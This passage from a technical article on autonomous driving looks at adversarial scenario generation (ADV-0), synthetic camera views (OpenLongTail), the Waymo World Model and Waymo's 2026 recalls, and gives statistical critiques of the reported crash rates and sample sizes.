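4. It trains the attacker to prefer the more harmful path in each pair, with a penalty for straying from realistic traffic.

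If p(y) is the probability of path y in ordinary traffic and J(y) is the driver's return against it, the attacker aims for

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{-J(y)/\tau}$$

A smaller τ makes the attacker more aggressive. This is exponential tilting, but ADV-0 doesn't correct for it with importance weights when it trains the driver. For the shortcut with a collision penalty of 100, a τ of 20 would raise the collision rate from 0.1% to about 13%, so the robot would avoid a route it should take.

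In the experiments, the extra danger didn't seem to cause this problem. The table shows average crash rates for drivers trained with six learning algorithms. The last column averages results from recorded traffic and four kinds of attack.

| Trained against | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes across all five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 32.0% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 28.7% |
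| CAT, an earlier attack method | 18.3% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 24.0% |

In recorded traffic, the ADV-0 drivers also completed more of their routes (74%) than drivers trained only on recorded traffic (69%). In especially dangerous scenes selected from real logs, where other vehicles reacted to the car, the ADV-0 drivers had a near-miss rate of 63%, compared with 90% for those trained only on recorded traffic.

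Still, a driver that crashes in one scene out of six is far from safe enough for the road. The improvement is in failures that are common in the simulator and may not carry over to failures that happen once in millions of miles. The drivers also didn't work from camera images, and the paper describes doing so as a hard extension.

The paper does prove a lower limit on performance in real traffic. It takes the driver's return against the attacker and subtracts

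$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$$

where V_max is the highest possible value and D measures how far the attacker's traffic is from ordinary traffic. With a typical γ of 0.99, the amount subtracted is 140 × V_max × √D. Even a D of 0.01 would subtract 14 times the highest possible value, so the limit would guarantee nothing useful.

### Generating the missing camera views

Ordinary dashcams record many rare events but usually show only the view ahead, and driving models need several camera views. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that works out how the camera moved and then generates matching side and rear views.

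They used the results to train Alpamayo R1, an existing driving model, and tested it in a closed-loop simulator, where the model's actions change its next inputs. Every row after the first includes the 10,000 random clips.

| Extra training data | Average score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Plus rare scenes with real camera views | 0.764 | 0% |
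| Plus rare scenes with generated views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Plus rare scenes with generated views, including Waymo's | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Liu and colleagues emphasize the rise from 0.534 to 0.748, but random clips accounted for about 85% of it, and the rare scenes added only 0.032. Generated views worked almost as well as real ones, which is encouraging for anyone with a large collection of dashcam videos.

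The collision rates are too uncertain to support many further conclusions. The percentages suggest about 18 test cases, so 11.1% would be two collisions and 5.6% would be one. Even with no collisions in 18 independent cases, the true collision rate could be as high as 15%.

Adding the Waymo scenes did not raise the average score. Scores rose for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, but fell from 0.747 to 0.699 at complex intersections. Liu and colleagues think the cause was a mismatch between the Waymo scenes and the original rare scenes. The original scenes included 671 examples where cones or closures changed the usual path, compared with 52 in the Waymo scenes, and 62 where a person directed traffic, compared with none. Adding more rare data doesn't necessarily help with the specific rare situations a car handles badly.

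### Simulating events the fleet has never met

Waymo introduced its own generator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a huge variety of videos. Waymo then trained it to produce camera images and lidar distance measurements. Engineers can request a scene in words, rearrange the road users, or replay a real drive with the car taking a different action. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road.

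A model trained only on Waymo's drives might give an elephant no probability at all, and more sampling can't fix that. Training on general video helps because the model has at least learned what an elephant looks like. But the simulated elephant may not behave realistically when a car approaches, and the model doesn't supply the real frequency of such encounters. Waymo's announcement gives no measurement of how much the simulations improve safety.

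### The 2026 recalls

The situations behind Waymo's recalls in 2026 were much less exotic. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into freeway construction zones at speed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, describes 13 times its cars entered these zones. Six were in Phoenix in April, where the cars passed ramp-closure signs. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, where the cars drove between cones into closed lanes.

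The filing attributes the Bay Area entries to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognize the construction zone, or both. More examples of construction zones might help if the car didn't recognize the zone. If it recognized the zone but gave it too little weight, the problem is closer to a clipped penalty, and more examples might not change the car's choice.

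In November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. One concerned closed freeway lanes and followed 11 incidents between October 1 and November 9. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the other, which concerned police hand signals, followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view.

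The filings don't show that a lack of training data was to blame. The cause field in the June report is blank, and the descriptions of the November defects don't mention training data. The Waymo scenes in the OpenLongTail study had no examples of people directing traffic, but the public dataset is only a small selection from Waymo's recordings. Construction zones were one of the dataset's 11 categories, so Waymo clearly knew that they mattered.

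The recalls also don't contradict the company's overall safety record. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in November's recall, and the reports don't include how often human drivers enter closed lanes. But 11 entries without a collision are weak evidence that entering is safe. Even if the entries were independent, the chance of a collision could be as high as 24% per entry. California's regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways without waiting for a collision, because of the repeated entries, which are common enough to count.

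### Fixing one situation at a time

Waymo has responded to each problem with a specific fix, and in several cases similar problems followed.

| Problem | Fix | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Software update in late 2025 | More violations, which led to a new investigation |
| Entering closed freeways in Phoenix | Temporary freeway limits and operational changes after April 19 | Seven entries in the Bay Area on May 18 |
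| Entering freeway construction zones | New software on all affected cars by June 29 | Eight closed-lane incidents from October 1 to November 6 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Software update on November 6 | Three more entries on November 9 |

For the last row, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the date of the update, and Rivers gives the date of the three entries. Claims Journal reports that most of the school-bus violations in the new investigation happened after the fix.

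The table suggests that the fixes were narrower than the problem. A ramp sign, a row of cones and a line of police cars look different, but the car should stay out in each case. The fixes may still have lowered the rate of mistakes, but nobody has published how many closed lanes the cars approached and avoided, so we can't tell.

Grouping failures by what the car did wrong may therefore be more useful than grouping them by what was on the road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars in the school-bus recall had stopped or were stopping for the bus, then set off again too early. The hand-signal recall also concerned cars that failed to stay stopped. The two faults may be unrelated, but an auditor who filed one under "buses" and the other under "police" would be unlikely to check whether they share a cause.

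When a fix isn't ready, Waymo can keep its cars away from the situation. It stopped driving on freeways nationwide in November. Earlier in the year, it had found that its cars might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes. NHTSA lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim remedy. Keeping cars away means fewer rides, but it doesn't depend on the car recognizing the danger, so it is a sensible choice while the cause is uncertain.

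### When the whole fleet makes the same mistake

The 13 entries in the June recall happened on just three days, with one on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. If the entries on each day had a common cause, they provide much less information than 13 independent ones. Putting each day's count into the formula for effective sample size gives

$$\frac{(1+5+7)^2}{1^2+5^2+7^2} = \frac{169}{75} \approx 2.3$$

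An entry rate calculated from these data would have a standard error of about 67%, compared with 28% if the entries were independent. Miles without an incident are also not independent when many cars with the same software pass the same closure.

Shared software also has a large advantage, since one correction can reach every car. Waymo began installing the June update on June 16 and had finished by June 29, faster than any safety campaign could retrain several thousand human drivers.

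An operator can warn its cars faster than it can update their software. When one car enters a closed lane, the operator can immediately route the others around that lane, even if nobody yet knows why the first car went in. Waymo's June changes included better identification of planned closures and more remote help for cars that enter one. The report to NHTSA doesn't give the times of the seven entries on May 18, so it isn't clear how many a warning from the first car could have prevented.
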